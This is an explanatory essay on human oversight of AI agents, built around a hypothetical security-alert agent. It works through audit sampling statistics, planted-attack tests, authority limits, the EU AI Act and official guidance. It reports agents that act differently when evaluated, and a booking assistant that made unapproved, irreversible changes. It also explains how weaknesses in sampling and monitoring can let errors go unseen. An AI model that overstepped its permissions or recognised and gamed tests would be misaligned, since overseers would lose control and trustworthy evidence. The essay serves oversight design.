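In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh call oversight "nominal" when it offers only the appearance of supervision. In their view, effective overseers must know enough about what the agent can and cannot do, observe enough of its actions, have real control over how it works, and intervene before a failure gets worse. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. The builders of the systems they observed put most of their effort into intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt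 is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

The primer draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, so it is better evidence of how oversight can fail than of how often it does. Passi and Singh also don't accept the sceptic's conclusion, because they think companies could create the missing conditions. They do not say how much knowledge or observation would be enough.

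### Judging an agent by its results

People often detect errors without seeing the evidence that led to them. A tenant doesn't need a boiler's sensor data to notice that the radiators are cold. If an AI agent's choices at a plant keep triggering emergency shutdowns, the shift manager can see that something is wrong.

But results reveal only some errors. One of the laboratory's tasks was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those figures, but it used a single fly to stand for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. On other data, the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer. A supervisor who relies on results therefore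 needs many varied cases, so that a bad method does not keep passing by luck.

Results help least with missed attacks, since a thief who copies the salary files leaves the originals in place.

### Auditing a random sample

The supervisor has no access to the evidence behind most decisions, but the company can pick a few decisions at random and give reviewers time to investigate them fully.

On the example day, the agent dismissed 9,882 alerts, two of which came from real attacks. Suppose reviewers investigate 300 of those dismissals, working blind, and find no attacks. If a share *m* of all the dismissals were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be about (1 − m)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

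(1 − m)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so m ≈ 0.01

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. When the sample contains no errors, it is about 3 divided by the sample size.

An error rate below 1% doesn't rule out that the agent missed every attack, because 1% of 9,882 is about 99 missed attacks and there were only 20 that day. An agent that missed all 20 would pass this audit 54% of the time, while the agent in the example would pass it 94% of the time, so a clean result is only weak evidence for the better agent. At ten minutes an alert, the audit takes 50 hours, or more than six shifts.

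A larger sample would help, but reviewers would have to check about 6,200 of the 9,882 dismissals and find no missed attacks before they could rule out three or more in the full set.

Audits become more useful as they accumulate. If reviewers check 300 dismissals every day for 30 days, they can expect to find about 18 missed attacks if the agent misses every attack, and about two if it is the agent in the example. That is enough to expose a very bad agent, but not to distinguish an agent that misses two attacks a day from one that misses four, because the expected counts are then about two and four, and chance could easily reverse them. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they see, but in Bono's phishing trial, analysts working without the agent's verdicts missed about a sixth of the malicious emails.

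### Sampling more where attacks are likelier

*Stratified sampling* means dividing the cases into groups, called strata, and sampling each group at its own rate. Suppose 500 of the dismissed alerts involve administrators' accounts or servers with valuable data, and the other 9,382 involve ordinary machines. The reviewers still have time for 300 checks, but they now make 250 in the high-risk group and 50 in the rest.

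If both missed attacks are in the high-risk group, the reviewers have a 75% chance of finding at least one, compared with 6% for a simple random sample of 300. A clean result would also rule out five or more missed attacks in the high-risk group.

If both missed attacks are among the ordinary machines, however, the chance of finding one falls to about 1%. A clean sample of 50 from that group is compatible with roughly 550 missed attacks, so it is almost no evidence that the rest of the group is clean. Stratified sampling helps only if the company has guessed correctly where attacks are likely to be.

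To estimate the total number of misses, reviewers have to undo the uneven sampling:

estimated misses = sum over groups of (group size × misses found / cases checked)

Each miss in the high-risk group therefore counts as 2, and each miss among the ordinary machines counts as about 188. If the sample happened to include just one miss from the ordinary machines, the combined estimate would be alarming, so the company should also report the groups separately.

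The agent should not choose the groups used for sampling. If reviewers sampled more heavily where the agent reports low confidence, an agent that is confidently wrong would put its worst mistakes in the group they hardly check. Assigning groups by fixed rules about machines and accounts avoids this problem.

### Planting attacks

Planted attacks are more efficient than random audits, because every test case gives information about the miss rate. Suppose the company plants 60 and the agent flags them all:

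(1 − m)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so m ≈ 0.049

The agent probably misses less than about 5% of attacks like these. An agent that misses 10%, as the invented one does, would catch all 60 only 0.2% of the time. A single miss would raise the upper bound on the agent's miss rate from 4.9% to 7.7%. Checking the answers takes almost no time because the company already knows them, but staging realistic attacks takes a lot of time.

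The result applies only to attacks like the planted ones. If five of the 20 real attacks each day use a method that nobody thought to plant, the agent could miss all five, a quarter of the real attacks, and still get a perfect score on the test. The 5% upper bound is also for all the planted attacks combined. If the company planted 20 attacks of each of three kinds, a perfect score would leave an upper bound of about 14% on the miss rate for any one kind.

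The agent may also recognise the tests. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations. Replaying real incidents at ordinary times makes the tests harder to recognise, but the company can't be sure that the agent hasn't recognised them.

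Planted attacks and random audits have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. Planted attacks measure the miss rate well for known methods, while audits can, with enough time and luck, find an attack that nobody had imagined.

Neither method shows whether the agent is right about PAY-07 today, so the sceptic's argument still largely holds here. Without seeing an agent's evidence, a supervisor can learn how often it is wrong, but usually not whether it is wrong in a particular case. If the supervisor has only the agent's report and a known error rate of 5%, clicking "Approve" leaves the error rate at about 5%.

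### Limiting what the agent may do

Oversight also may not require detecting errors. A bank that lets each card withdraw at most £300 a day limits what a thief can take, even if nobody notices the theft. Similarly, the company can limit its agent to disconnecting five machines an hour. If the agent malfunctions for a whole eight-hour night, whatever the cause, it can disconnect at most 40.

Such a limit doesn't help with attacks that the agent wrongly dismisses. The company can also restrict dismissals, for example by letting the agent recommend closing an alert about the payroll server but not close it. If the servers and accounts on this list produce 40 alerts a day, a person can check them all in just under seven hours. The list has to stay short because checking each alert takes someone's time.

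How much authority an agent should have depends partly on whether people can undo its actions. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant asked to book gym classes in Australia. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. The harm was small, but the same mistake by an agent with access to a company's servers could be serious.

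The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. People should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. This last point matters because an agent that decides when to ask could misjudge the cases where it most needs to. The invented company might set these rules:

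| Action | Can people undo it? | The agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect an office laptop | Yes, within minutes | Acts alone, up to five an hour |
| Disconnect the payroll server | Yes, but salaries may be late | Acts alone, and a person reviews it at once |
| Dismiss an alert about an ordinary machine | Only until an attacker does damage | Acts alone, and reviewers check a sample |
| Dismiss an alert about the payroll server | Only until an attacker does damage | Recommends |
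| Erase a machine | No, unless someone has copied the disk | Asks first |
| Delete logs | No | None |

Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on preparation. If the company copies the disk before erasing PAY-07, it can restore the server and still examine the evidence. Reversibility can also change over time. Reopening a dismissed alert takes one click, but it doesn't undo an attacker's theft of files in the meantime. Many reversible actions can also add up to serious harm, which is why the limit on laptops applies to the hourly total.

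Asking for approval gives the supervisor control over an action only if the answer can still stop it. If the agent erases the only copy of PAY-07's data and then asks for approval, the request is really a notification, because the data is gone whatever the supervisor answers. The supervisor can still warn the payroll staff and withdraw the agent's permission to erase anything else, but neither step recovers the data. The supervisor also lacks control if the action goes ahead automatically after 30 seconds but the request takes ten minutes to check.

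If an agent has to ask a person before acting, an attacker can keep working while it waits for the answer. In the Illinois break-in of November 2021, the attacker downloaded files to the server two minutes after getting in. A sensible compromise is to let the agent take reversible steps immediately, such as disconnecting the server, but require it to ask before taking irreversible ones.

Asking the supervisor before the agent acts doesn't answer the sceptic if the supervisor still has only the agent's report. The company should therefore provide separate evidence for the few actions that need approval. Before the agent erases PAY-07, other software could fetch the suspicious file for an analyst to examine. In a plant, engineers could run the proposed action in a simulator. Such checks would be practical for two or three erasures a week, though not for 10,000 alerts a day.

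Zhu and Cai propose a rule called *justified delegation* for changing these limits over time. Under this rule, a company should widen an agent's authority only when it has evidence that it can trace where the agent's information comes from, keep the agent within its limits, detect failures, recover from them safely and keep people suitably in control. They present the rule as a guideline, not a tested method. By this rule, catching 60 planted attacks without a miss might justify letting the agent dismiss more alerts by itself, but not letting it erase servers, because the test measured detection and not recovery.

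### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to detect and deal with anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely (list reproduced in Algolia's *Article 14*).

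These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

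Even then, some agents will be exempt. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling more units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An agent's developer may replace the underlying language model every few months, and companies will probably disagree about whether that counts as a significant change. AI in machinery will follow separate rules, which the European Commission must bring into line with the Act by August 2028.

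Article 14 may not cover the hypothetical security agent. An agent that keeps a reactor's pressure within limits could count as a "safety component", which the amended law defines partly as something whose failure endangers people or property. An agent that sorts a company's alerts less clearly meets that definition, and even a safety component is high-risk only in certain products and sectors.

The duty to detect anomalies amounts to accepting the sceptic's first premise, but Article 14 sets no acceptable miss rate or minimum number of tests. Its approach to automation bias also looks weak. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Bono's trial supports that concern, because analysts who knew roughly how often the agent's verdicts were wrong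 still missed 46% of the malicious emails it labelled safe.

Official guidance for industrial plants is more specific, though voluntary. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight other agencies, covers the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. It also advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It recommends that plants keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control, and set performance thresholds for doing so.

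Several of the recommendations address the problem of inputs that people cannot inspect. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. They also want operators to know how often a system gives false positives and false negatives, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of real events. This is good advice, but the guidance does not explain the hardest part, which is how to measure false negatives when real events are rare.

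The Australian-led guidance on agents goes further and advises organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an agent that can disconnect a payroll server. Companies that want agents for security work will probably ignore this advice, so the guidance's more detailed recommendations, such as preventing agents from writing to logs, may matter more in practice.

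### Deciding what to monitor

Detailed records don't solve the problem if nobody can read them. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer this one question.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that regulators are relying on monitoring systems that do not yet exist in mature form. They recommend that companies monitor agents according to risk, so that an agent checking loan applications gets much closer attention than one summarising meetings. They also recommend that companies record less, just as network engineers often log only one packet in a thousand.

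Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend running a check that takes little computation on everything, and a more intensive analysis only on what that check flags. Anthropic used this approach for the classifiers that screen its models' output, and reduced the extra computation from 23% to about 1%.

This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it suits common problems better than rare ones. Sampling one in a thousand of the invented agent's dismissals would give reviewers about ten alerts a day and a 0.2% chance of seeing at least one of the two missed attacks. The more intensive analysis can't find anything that the initial check failed to flag.

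One objection is that companies should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen are only partly right when they reply that monitoring can catch failures nobody has predicted, while restrictions cannot prevent them. The limit of five disconnections an hour works even if nobody has predicted why the agent will malfunction, although someone had to realise that disconnecting machines could do harm. Monitoring also depends on prediction, since people have to decide what to log and which patterns should raise a flag.

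All of this takes more than one supervisor. Passi and Singh warn that the person nominally in charge can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. They recommend that companies decide in advance who can stop an agent, inspect its records or demand a rerun, and give those people the time and training to do it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, reports a related proposal by the scholar Green to move responsibility from individuals to institutions. The institutions would have to justify and evaluate an AI system and submit it to democratic review.

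In the hypothetical company, auditing 300 dismissals a day would occupy six people, and someone else would have to design the planted attacks. The supervisor can ask for this work and act on the results, for example by withdrawing the agent's permission to close server alerts. If the company won't pay for the work but still requires the supervisor to certify that the agent is catching attacks, the supervisor should refuse.
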